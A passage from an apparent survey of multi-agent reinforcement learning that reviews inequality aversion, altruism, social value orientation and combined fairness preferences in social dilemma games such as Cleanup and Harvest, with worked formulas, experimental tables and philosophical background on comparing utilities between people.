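Both games involve the temporal credit assignment problem, since the harm from defecting comes long after the act. Hughes and colleagues call inequality aversion an "early warning system" for such dilemmas and argue that it removes the need to connect the act to the later harm. Defecting usually puts an agent ahead of the others straight away, so an agent averse to being ahead receives a penalty while it is still defecting. Aversion to being behind works indirectly, because the other agents fall behind as soon as the defection happens and fine the defector within a few steps.

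They tested this idea by delaying the intrinsic reward. The agents had the same preference, but the penalty for a gap reached them some time after the gap opened. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of the aversion to being ahead. In Harvest, agents averse to being behind policed the others effectively only when the penalty coincided with the over-harvesting.

The test rules out the explanation that any penalty for inequality makes agents more cooperative no matter when it arrives. It is weaker evidence that the penalty has to be based on inequality. Reinforcement learning generally works less well with delayed signals, so another prompt penalty for defecting, such as one for picking the last apple in a patch, might also have worked, and might also have failed when delayed. The advantage of inequality aversion is that the designer does not have to know in advance which actions cause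 harm. The method only requires harmful agents to earn more reward than the others.

### When cooperation pays in the short term

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues use a simple model to show how the preference changes an agent's short-term incentives. Imagine a large group in which a share p of the agents cooperate. Over a short period, each cooperator earns c and each defector earns d, which is more. These amounts do not depend on what the others do, because the harm from defecting has not arrived yet. The average payoff in the group is d − p(d − c), so a defector is ahead of the average by p(d − c). If all the agents have an aversion to being ahead with weight β, a defector's payoff after the penalty is

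d − βp(d − c)

A cooperator is ahead of nobody and keeps c. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when c > d − βp(d − c). Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by −(d − c), which reverses the inequality, gives

βp > 1

Cooperation can sustain itself in the short term once the weight times the share of cooperators exceeds 1.

Since p cannot be more than 1, this condition requires β to be greater than 1, outside the range Fehr and Schmidt allowed. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, a β of 0.4 was enough, because exploiting a cooperator gained the defector only 2 while opening a gap of 5. In the short-term model, the others have not yet lost anything, so the gap between a defector and a cooperator is no larger than the defector's gain.

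The running sum makes up for a β of 0.05, which seems far too small by this standard. If a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator on every step, the gap between their running sums grows towards 1/(1 − decay). *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of running sum with a decay of 0.975. At that decay the gap grows towards 40 and gets halfway there in about 27 steps, early in an episode of 1,000. The effective weight is then 0.05 × 40 = 2 per step for each unit of the defector's advantage. With this weight, an agent does better by cooperating when more than half the group cooperates.

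The result depends heavily on the decay. At 0.9, the gap grows only tenfold and the effective weight is 0.5, so the condition can't hold even if everyone else cooperates. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used an intermediate decay of λ = 0.95, with α = 0 and β = 0.05, for the inequality-averse agents it included as a comparison in Cleanup. If the discount factor was 0.99, a common choice, the effective weight was about 0.84, just short of what the model requires. Two experiments with the same β can therefore test preferences of very different strength.

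When the effective weight is well above 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more from eating another apple than it gains. Mohamed and colleagues saw the result in Cleanup, where agents with a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating altogether.

The appendix treats aversion to being behind in a similar way. Cooperators trail the average by (1 − p)(d − c), and the further they trail, the more they resent it and the more they fine others. Suppose this lowers a cooperator's payoff by k(1 − p)(d − c) and a defector's by K(1 − p)(d − c), where K is larger than k because most of the fines hit defectors. Cooperating is then the better choice when

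(K − k)(1 − p) > 1

The share of cooperators now has the opposite effect. The table shows both cases for c = 1 and d = 2. The first case uses an effective β of 2, and the second uses K = 3 and k = 1. Each pair lists the cooperator's payoff first.

| Share of cooperators | Aversion to being ahead | Aversion to being behind, with fines |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1, 1.5 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 50% | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
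| 75% | 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 1.25 |

When agents dislike being ahead, each does better by doing what the majority does. Half the group cooperating is therefore a tipping point, and a group that starts with fewer cooperators moves towards defection. With fines, an agent does better by cooperating when defectors are common and by defecting when they are rare, so the group moves towards the halfway point from either side. This fits the finding that aversion to being ahead must be widespread in a group to work, whereas one agent that dislikes being behind can change a group of defectors.

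Hughes and colleagues also use the model to explain why each aversion succeeded in only one game. Aversion to being ahead works only if several agents already cooperate, and they say this happens in Cleanup because agents there learn to cooperate first. In Harvest, agents learn to defect first, so those that dislike being behind have defectors to punish.

The model assumes, however, that fines hit defectors more than cooperators. Hughes and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. An agent that keeps away from the one firing may end up cooperating, as in Harvest, where keeping away leaves apples uneaten. Agents that fire may also avoid hitting others that could fire back. But neither reason guarantees this pattern, and without it agents can keep firing until the group's return is deeply negative, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents did.

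Another weak point is the assumption that short-term payoffs stay the same however many agents cooperate. A referee questioned the straight lines this produces. The assumption is particularly doubtful in Cleanup, where cleaning soon produces apples for everyone. The model also doesn't explain the division of labour that emerged there. If one of the two cleaners stopped, it would be ahead of only one of its four companions, the remaining cleaner. With p at a quarter, the effective weight would have to be above 4 to keep it working. The appendix explains why the number of cooperators matters, but it can't predict how many agents in a real group will end up cooperating.

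### Three games modelled on the dictator game

Hughes and colleagues built three small two-agent games to check that the adapted formula still produced the behaviour economists had seen in people. The agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button.

- **Dictate apples:** All the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press a button at any time to send every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
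- **Give apples:** Both rooms have apples, but the left room has twice as many. The left agent's button adds apples to the right room at no cost to itself.
- **Take apples:** The left room again has twice as many. The right agent's button destroys all the apples remaining in the left room and gains it nothing.

A purely selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the ordinary A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed significantly more often in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed the button in Take apples, which destroyed the richer agent's food.

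In Dictate apples, the agent can also choose how much to give, since it can eat for a while before it presses. Hughes and colleagues point out that most people in dictator experiments offer between 10 and 50% of the money. Their games show that the agents share when the formula predicts they should, but not that α = 5 and β = 0.05 reproduce the amounts people give. They chose those weights based on results in the larger games.

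### Limits the researchers acknowledged

Hughes and colleagues concede that agents averse to being ahead are "quite exploitable". Such an agent keeps working for the group even when selfish companions take the benefit, so nearly every agent in the group needs the same aversion. A referee asked what the method was for, given this weakness. A designer who controls every agent could train them all on the group's total reward, and one who controls only some would expose those agents to exploitation.

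In the published appendix, Hughes and colleagues respond to the first half of that challenge. They wanted to understand how cooperation can arise among individuals with separate interests, and a shared reward would remove those separate interests. They add that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to the partners they trained with. These reasons make inequality aversion a reasonable subject for research, but they don't settle whether a designer should build it into an agent that will meet strangers.

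The method also compares agents by the rewards they have already received rather than those they can expect. When rewards depend heavily on chance, it can't distinguish an agent that has just been lucky from one that has taken too much. It also counts an agent that has just cleaned the river as badly off, even if a field of apples is about to grow for it. Wang and colleagues later tried a version that compares agents' predicted future rewards instead.

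Finally, someone has to choose how strong each aversion should be and how many agents should have it. Hughes and colleagues searched through combinations of weights, and the best choice differed between their two games. Wang and colleagues replaced this search with simulated evolution, in which the weights changed over many generations of agents. Hughes and colleagues expected the choice to be hardest in games where players have unequal positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the difficulty in a version of Harvest where half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the others. The low earners, who could not avoid being behind, stopped moving.

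## How an agent can know what others receive, and what should be equal

An inequality-averse agent has to know how much the others receive. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the simulation supplied that information, and most later researchers have kept this arrangement. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, from July 2026, still uses it.

Mohamed and colleagues point out that, outside a simulation, people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. If agents were asked to report their own rewards, an agent could win concessions by understating them.

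Demir and colleagues partly relaxed the requirement. Their agents learned how another agent was doing only while it was in view, and they passed on what they had last heard about agents that were out of sight. Groups with this local information cooperated at least as well as groups with full information, although the two kinds of group also differed in how they compared rewards. The agents still had to disclose their rewards honestly to any agent nearby.

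### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues withheld the others' rewards completely. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It learns, for example, that stepping onto an apple brings 1. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions to work out what it would have earned in their place. Agent i's estimate of agent j's reward is

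r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

where fᵢ is agent i's model of its own reward, aⱼ is j's action, and oⱼ and oⱼ′ are what j observed before and after acting. The agent keeps a running sum of these estimates for each of the others and puts the sums into the usual inequality-aversion formula. Mohamed and colleagues call the result a self-referenced social preference.

The estimate can match the other agent's true reward only if the same events give every agent the same reward, as they do in the main experiments. The model also needs enough examples. An agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples, so its model could lose the ability to estimate the reward from eating one. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments and keeps training the model on them. The social part of the reward is off for the first 20,000 steps so that the model has time to learn.

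The method replaces one kind of privileged information with another. During training, each agent receives the others' observations, which tell it more than watching them would. A car maker, for example, would need its competitors' camera footage to train its cars this way. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

### Two ways to use the estimates

The agents learn with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method like the one Hughes and colleagues used. The advantage is the result of an action minus the critic's prediction, and a positive advantage makes the action more likely. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding the social preference in two places.

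One version reduces an agent's reward when the agent seems to be ahead of the others, as in the original method, so both the critic and the advantage change too.

The other version changes the advantage instead of the reward. The agent uses its own critic to score how much better or worse than predicted things went for each of the others, then adds the average score, times a weight, to its own advantage. Suppose an agent cleans the river instead of eating, its own advantage is −1, the others' average score is 0.8, and the weight is 2. The total is −1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the agent becomes more likely to clean again.

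Inequality aversion worked well only when applied to the reward. When it is applied to the advantage, being ahead shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores but never penalizes the agent, so the agent has no incentive to close the gap. Simple altruism, which adds the others' gains instead of comparing them, generally did better in the advantage.

### Giving a cleaner credit for future apples

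Mohamed and colleagues added a look-ahead to correct the running sum's neglect of future rewards, which makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor. Agent i asks its own critic how much reward would follow from j's position, and adds part of that value to j's running sum:

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + wγVᵢ(oⱼ′), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − decay)

Here eᵢⱼ is i's running sum for j, Vᵢ is i's critic, and γ is the discount factor. The weight w puts the two quantities on the same scale. An agent that earns 1 on every step has a future value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but its running sum levels off at 10 if the decay is 0.9. In that case w is 0.1.

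Suppose an eater has a running sum of 2 and a cleaner has 0. The critic values the eater's position at 10, because its patch is nearly bare, and the cleaner's at 25. The totals are then about 3 and 2.5, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5. An agent averse to being ahead no longer has a strong reason to stop eating.

### What happened when agents saw the whole map

Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each type of agent on a few trial runs and then trained it from scratch in eight new ones. These are the averages for Cleanup with five agents:

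| Type of agent | Collective return | Nash welfare | Return of poorest agent | Cleaning done by two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 | – |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 96% |
| Altruistic, estimated rewards in the advantage | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 | – |
| Inequality-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 51% |

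The second row is the group of eaters and cleaners described earlier, which produced the most. The inequality-averse agents in the last row produced about 12% less but divided both the apples and the work far more evenly. Their Nash welfare of 270 equals their average return, so everyone earned nearly the same. The two poorest agents still did 51% of the cleaning, more than the equal share of 40%.

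Estimated rewards worked better than true ones, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because true rewards make a cleaner look too far behind. With a strong aversion to being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak aversion, which did less to make them share the work. But the agents in the last row also had the look-ahead, which those with true rewards lacked. The look-ahead roughly doubled the collective return of the agents with estimated rewards, so without it they would have produced less than the 964 of the agents with true rewards.

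But the look-ahead does not explain every result. With seven agents, estimated rewards gave a collective return of 1,069 without the look-ahead and 1,006 with it, while true rewards gave 345. With three agents, true rewards did better, at 820 compared with 664 for estimated rewards. Small errors in the estimates may make inequality-averse agents less sensitive to brief gaps in reward, which matters more in a larger group, but Mohamed and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

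They also used a game called Escape Room, in which three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Inequality-averse agents using estimates of the others' rewards reached 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever and lost 1 each in every episode.

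To spread the burden of pulling the lever, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a ledger of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes. Agents that had been ahead got less reward for further gains. With the ledger, even the poorest agent earned about 1.3 per episode, but the total fell to about 13. The agents shared the lever-pulling but did not coordinate it. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. Five agents choosing independently at that rate would produce exactly three pullers only 18% of the time, which matched the observed rate. In a related test with altruistic agents, a shared ledger of true returns did not help either. The agents could track who had pulled the lever before, but they had no way to agree on who should pull it next.

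### Why Harvest went badly

The average collective return of −1,935 reported earlier for Harvest came from inequality-averse agents with true rewards. Its 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 4,576, so the average doesn't describe a typical run. An interval that wide would be consistent with one run collapsing to about −15,500 while the other seven ended near zero. A loss that large would require about 300 hits from the fining beam per episode. Mohamed and colleagues' report that these agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another also fits this explanation.

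The result looks very different from that of Hughes and colleagues, who found in 2018 that one agent averse to being behind could make a whole group harvest sustainably. The fine was the same in both studies, but much else had changed:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 | 7 |
| What each agent saw | A 15-by-15 window | The whole map |
| Learning method | A3C | PPO |
| Agents with the aversion | As few as one | All seven |
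| Runs reported | Only those in which every agent learned to collect apples | All eight |

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown. The number of agents with the aversion is a likely factor, because one agent that fines over-harvesters polices the others, while seven can keep retaliating. Group size probably matters too. With nine agents, the average fell to −12,818, and most other types of agent with social preferences also ended far below zero. In both studies, fines greatly reduced rewards.

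In groups of seven, inequality-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead avoided the collapse but achieved little else. Their collective return was 271, compared with 211 for selfish agents, and their poorest member earned almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the absence of fighting to a weaker aversion to being behind, which the tuning had selected, so the estimates do not explain it. The estimates were also least accurate in Harvest, because the fine of 50 dominated what the reward model learned.

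Mohamed and colleagues included a control group of agents that ignored the others entirely and only had their own rewards rescaled. This group had the highest Nash welfare of any in Harvest, at 42, so high Nash welfare in this game does not prove that agents care about one another.

### When agents see only part of the map

The results above depend on agents seeing the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the experiments with the 15-by-15 window that Hughes and colleagues had used. In Cleanup, the inequality-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead had shared the work well when they saw the whole map, but they earned nothing with the window. Agents with a memory of earlier observations collected only about 400 apples.

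Two tests suggest that the look-ahead caused the failure. Removing it raised the return of agents with estimated rewards from zero to 111, and agents with true rewards collected 573 apples without it and none with it. The reward estimates were not the cause, since their correlation with the true rewards stayed between 0.98 and 0.99. The critic has to estimate another agent's prospects from a small window onto a different part of the map, and when that estimate is wrong, an agent averse to being ahead reacts to a gap that does not exist.

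Altruistic agents that used the estimates in the advantage still produced about 1,280 apples, as they had with the full view. Errors in those estimates add noise to what the agent learns from an action, but they don't reduce its reward for eating. For inequality aversion, the difficulty is now predicting others' prospects rather than seeing their rewards, and no version in the study predicted them well with a partial view.

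### Equality of what?

Even an agent with perfect information must choose what to compare. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford University, Sen (1979) asked which measure people who favour equality should use. Which division counts as equal depends on the measure. Suppose A and B have 12 apples to divide, and A gets a reward of 1 per apple while B gets 2. A cleaned the river for three hours and B for one. To stay healthy, A needs 4 apples and B needs 8.

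| What the division equalizes | Apples for A and B | Reward for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Money, if all apples sell at the same price | 6, 6 | 6, 12 |
| Reward | 8, 4 | 8, 8 |
| Desert, as apples per hour worked | 9, 3 | 9, 6 |
| Need, as the share of each one's need that is met | 4, 8 | 4, 16 |

Equalizing effort would have meant two hours of cleaning each, but it wouldn't have determined how to divide the apples. Someone who cared only about the total reward would give all 12 apples to B.

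The standard formula for inequality aversion compares rewards, so it favours the second row, where B gets half as many apples as A because B gets more out of each one. That may seem reasonable if B simply enjoys apples more, but not if B is hungry. The reward is 2 in both cases, so an agent that sees only rewards cannot tell them apart.

Comparing money avoids the question of how much each party enjoys an apple, but *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, explains that an extra hundred pounds means more to someone who has little than to someone who has a lot. Judging desert requires a record of who did what and a decision about whether to count hours or results. To judge need, an agent needs a standard of what counts as enough, which rewards do not supply.

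Sen was dissatisfied with measures based on wealth, utility, and the basic goods and liberties that the philosopher John Rawls proposed. According to the Equity Initiative, the lecture began Sen's work on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. In an article also called *Equality of What?*, Cohen proposed "equality of access to advantage" instead. Both proposals concern people's opportunities. If A and B could each have eaten or cleaned as they pleased, they might have no reason to complain about unequal harvests. An agent that compares only the rewards others have received cannot account for these opportunities.

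Mohamed and colleagues tested a similar case in a version of Cleanup where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. In every type of group, those two agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward.

Agents that estimate others' rewards from their own valuations equalize apples, as in the first row of the table, although the formula is supposed to equalize rewards. When an agent that values apples at 1 sees another eat 100, it estimates a reward of 100, even if the true reward is 200. An agent that values apples at 2 estimates a reward of 200 when its companion eats 100, even if the true reward is 100. If both eat the same number, each concludes that their rewards are equal.

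Agents with true rewards could see the difference but did not act on it. The experiment reused the settings from the ordinary version of Cleanup, including the weak aversion to being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues say a stronger aversion would be a better test. The agents with estimated rewards divided the return more evenly overall. Among inequality-averse groups, the poorest agent earned 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true ones.

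Demir and colleagues chose yet another measure for their version of Harvest with high and low earners. Comparing raw rewards had made the low earners stop moving or, under a related preference for equality, aim their beams at the high earners to narrow the gap. Demir and colleagues therefore had each agent rescale its running sum to its own range:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

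They explain the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Of the sentences each could have received, the betrayer got the shortest and the partner the longest, yet comparing only the years served makes the betrayer look like the victim.

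With this change, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest. The measure is good at detecting who is taking advantage of whom, but it ignores permanent disadvantages. A low earner gets a score of 1 whenever it matches its own best earnings, even if those are very low. Demir and colleagues partly compensated by weighting the social preference more heavily for high earners, much like a progressive tax, but they had to set the weights by hand.

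### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can compare how well off two people are. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone who cannot use a concert ticket and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most. Most people would feel able to choose, although they have direct access only to their own feelings. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific basis, and according to the essay *Welfare economics*, most economists came to agree.

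If Robbins was right, inequality aversion makes no sense when payoffs stand for well-being. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics in general would have little or no content without comparisons of utility between people.

Harsanyi distinguishes between comparing differences (who would gain more from a change, as with the ticket) and comparing levels (who is better off). Maximizing the total requires only comparisons of differences, while Rawls's concern for the worst-off requires only comparisons of levels.

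The Fehr–Schmidt formula requires comparing both people's utility levels and their gains, so it is more demanding than a rule that needs only one of these comparisons. Suppose A and B each have a utility of 8, and another apple would give B 2 more. If someone adds 10 to every number on B's scale, B still gains 2 from the apple, so a person who maximizes total utility makes the same choices as before. An inequality-averse person can choose differently, because B is now 10 ahead. If someone doubles B's scale instead, the choices of both the total-maximizer and the inequality-averse person can change.

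Harsanyi notes that comparing people's well-being would be easy if everyone had the same utility function, because you could then ask how well off you would be in the other person's position. Mohamed and colleagues rely on this assumption. Since people differ, Harsanyi proposes a more general function, V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R represents the personal characteristics that determine how much satisfaction they get from it. To judge someone else's well-being, you would use both their A and their R, but the self-referenced agents use the other's A with their own R.

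Harsanyi admits that nobody knows the true form of V and that people will misjudge others, especially those from very different backgrounds. The possibility of error does not make these judgements meaningless. He thinks the difficulties are small for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes but serious for things like esoteric art, where an outsider may be unable to tell real enjoyment from self-deception.

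The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a stronger claim in 1995, that people compare utilities by mentally simulating one another and that this method is reliable. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) examines whether it is reliable. Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) substantially revises Harsanyi's idea that an observer can rank possible lives by imagining being in each person's position. Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024) concludes that several newer models, like one of Harsanyi's, still do not let anyone compare how strong two people's preferences are.

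A designer can at least read an artificial agent's reward, but the scale is largely arbitrary. Doubling all of an agent's rewards does not change which policy is best for it, so observers may be unable to infer the scale from its behaviour. If agents compared their true rewards, a developer could make its own agent look worse off by using small numbers, and inequality-averse agents would then give way to it. Self-reference prevents this because each observer applies its own scale to everyone. For the same reason, an observer using self-reference cannot detect that one agent needs twice as many apples as another.

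## Other built-in dispositions: altruism, reciprocity and moral rules

An inequality-averse agent reacts to gaps in reward, whatever caused them. Researchers have also built agents that value other agents' rewards for their own sake, that answer cooperation with cooperation, or that follow a moral rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, most of these dispositions can stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator, but they differ much more in how the agent treats a defector.

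### Adding rewards instead of comparing them

The simplest alternative appeared in 2017, a year before inequality aversion reached sequential social dilemmas. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, defined a prosocial agent as one that maximizes a weighted sum of its own reward and its partner's:

Uᵢ = (1 − w) rᵢ + w rⱼ

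An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with w = 1 counts only its partner's reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial agent values exploiting a cooperator at 5(1 − w) and mutual cooperation at 3, so it prefers to cooperate once w exceeds 0.4. Inequality aversion has the same threshold for β. The two preferences differ against a defector. An inequality-averse agent values being exploited at −5α, so it defects in return. A prosocial agent values being exploited at 5w, because its partner gets 5, and prefers this to the 1 from mutual defection when w exceeds 0.2. Prosocial reward therefore removes the incentive to defect out of fear as well as greed, but at w = 0.5 the agent accepts an outcome in which it earns nothing.

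Peysakhovich and Lerer focused mainly on Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already stable and the obstacle is the risk of hunting alone. In their version, two hunters get 2 each and anyone who forages gets 1. Suppose someone who hunts alone gets −2. A selfish agent then hunts only if it estimates at least a 0.75 probability that its partner will hunt. For a prosocial agent the threshold is 0.75(1 − w), or 0.375 at equal weights, because it also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone. Inequality aversion helps far less here. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 the threshold is still about 0.68, because a lone hunter gets a low payoff and an added penalty for having less than its partner.

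A lower threshold enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which two learning agents end up hunting together. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this range grows with the prosociality of either player. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore improve the outcome for both, and the prosocial agent can itself earn more reward than a selfish one would.

The experiments showed that that advantage can fade quickly in larger groups. With two players, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. With five players on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but when every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a team project whose success depended on the member who made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

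Whether one prosocial agent helped also depended on the game. In one small grid world, two agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and gave both of them 2 points. One prosocial agent helped here because its partner soon came across mature plants and learned to wait. In another game, a stag chased whichever agent was closer. Early in training, that agent tended to run into the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so one prosocial agent made little difference.

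Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a true social dilemma. They also preferred weights of no more than 0.5. With such a weight, an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains at least as much. At w = 0.8, it would give up 3 apples so that its partner could have 1.

More recent work tries to measure how much weight agents must give to others' rewards to resolve a dilemma. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agents exchange a fixed proportion of their rewards, and the self-interest level is the largest share they can keep while resolving the dilemma. For the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 60%. In more complex games, the method trains selfish agents, then gradually raises the share they exchange until they start to cooperate. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) works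 out when a dilemma can be resolved, using a related measure of how strongly a game's payoffs encourage selfish behaviour.

Guo and colleagues found that in all of their test worlds, agents had to exchange some rewards to reach a good outcome. But if agents share all their rewards, an agent that does nothing still gets its share.

Altruism has also done better recently than inequality aversion in Harvest, where inequality-averse agents fined one another heavily. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents for others' gains, estimated through the advantage, the group collected about twice as much as selfish agents and ate its apples four times later in the episode on average. Altruists that saw the true rewards collected still more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. A weighted sum does not penalize this inequality, because an apple adds the same amount whichever of the other agents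 eats it.

### Social value orientation: one name for two preferences

Social psychologists describe how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others as an angle, called social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an intrinsic reward. First, the agent measures how reward is currently divided:

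θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward )

The angle is 0° when the agent has everything, 45° when it has as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it has nothing. The designer gives the agent a target angle, and the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k · | target − θ |

With k = 0.05 per degree, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this to agents with two different targets:

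| | Both cooperate | Agent is exploited | Agent exploits | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Angle** | 45° | 90° | 0° | 45° |
| **Utility with a target of 45°** | 3 | −2.25 | 2.75 | 1 |
| **Utility with a target of 90°** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.25 |

The agent with a target of 45° cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, just as an inequality-averse agent would, and McKee and colleagues liken it to inequality aversion. The agent with a target of 90° cooperates in both cases. The angle depends only on how reward is divided, so it is the same whether each player gets 1 or 3. The agent prefers 3 each only because its own reward is higher.

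Other researchers use the angle to set the weights in a sum:

cos φ · own reward + sin φ · average reward of the others

This formula is another form of prosocial reward. Once φ exceeds about 34°, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. An agent "at 45°" therefore cooperates with a defector under this formula but retaliates under the first one. Mohamed and colleagues added the weighted sum to the agent's ordinary reward, so their results for social value orientation are weak evidence about agents with a target angle.

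McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. When all the agents in a population had the same target, the average results were:

| Target | Collective return, Harvest variant | Equality, Harvest variant | Collective return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

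The Harvest variant arranged the apples in separate patches. The selfless agents produced by far the most in both games, but a few of them received most of it. If everyone wants the others to have the reward, somebody still has to eat the apples, and a minority of agents specialized in doing so. (Populations that mixed different targets avoided much of this problem.)

A preference for equal division might still help in Cleanup, despite the poor results at 45°. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the preference, k, by testing agents with a target of 90°, then used the same values for all agents. A target of 45° might have needed a stronger penalty.

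### Combining altruism with fairness

A group of altruists may divide its rewards badly, and a group that cares only about equality may have little to divide. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* addresses both problems with one formula. Wei and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2022, although they did not post it on arXiv until July 2026, so it belongs to the same period as the experiments of McKee and colleagues. For two agents, the utility is

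U = [ a · (own reward)^ρ + (1 − a) · (other's reward)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

The selfishness coefficient a runs from 0 (selfless) to 1 (selfish). The fairness coefficient ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 the formula reduces to the weighted sum, which ignores equality. (The paper's text gives this role to ρ = 0, which contradicts its formula.) As ρ falls, an unequal pair of rewards counts for less, and in the limit only the smaller reward counts. Wei and colleagues treat gains and losses separately because the formula does not work for negative numbers.

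They used a = 0.3 in both games, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. The same settings give these utilities in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Fairness coefficient | Both cooperate | Agent is exploited | Agent exploits | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 3 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 3 | 2.76 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1 |

An agent with any of these settings cooperates with a cooperator. With ρ = 1 or 0.6 it also cooperates with a defector, but with ρ = 0.2 it slightly prefers to defect in return. Changing the fairness coefficient can move an agent from unconditional altruism towards behaving like an inequality-averse agent.

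The method compares the discounted rewards that each agent receives after a given step, whereas the usual inequality-averse agent compares sums of past rewards in which older rewards count less. Training therefore requires a record of every agent's later rewards.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents. In their main Cleanup experiment, attempts to clean failed half the time, and they trained each type of agent ten times. The rewards below are totals for the pair over a 1,000-step episode, and the version of the equality score used here is 0 when one agent receives everything.

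| Type of agent | Reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup | Runs in which both cleaned | Reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 720 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 580 |
| Inequality-averse | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 430 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 490 |

When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and in three of ten with inequality aversion. Inequality-averse pairs became more equal mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner, rather than because it helped clean.

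Varying one coefficient at a time showed the effect of each. In Cleanup, agents cleaned more as they became less selfish, but equality collapsed when they were almost selfless. A stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the total amount. In Harvest, altruism accounted for nearly all the improvement, since two agents can strip an orchard together and still be equal.

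The Harvest comparison is weaker evidence than the Cleanup one, since Wei and colleagues trained each type from a single random starting point. Groups of two are also an easy case. When they tried five agents in Harvest, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 did not completely prevent the decline. Another limitation they report is that these agents seldom punish free riders. An altruist has good reason not to, because each fine greatly reduces the group's total reward.

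### Reciprocity

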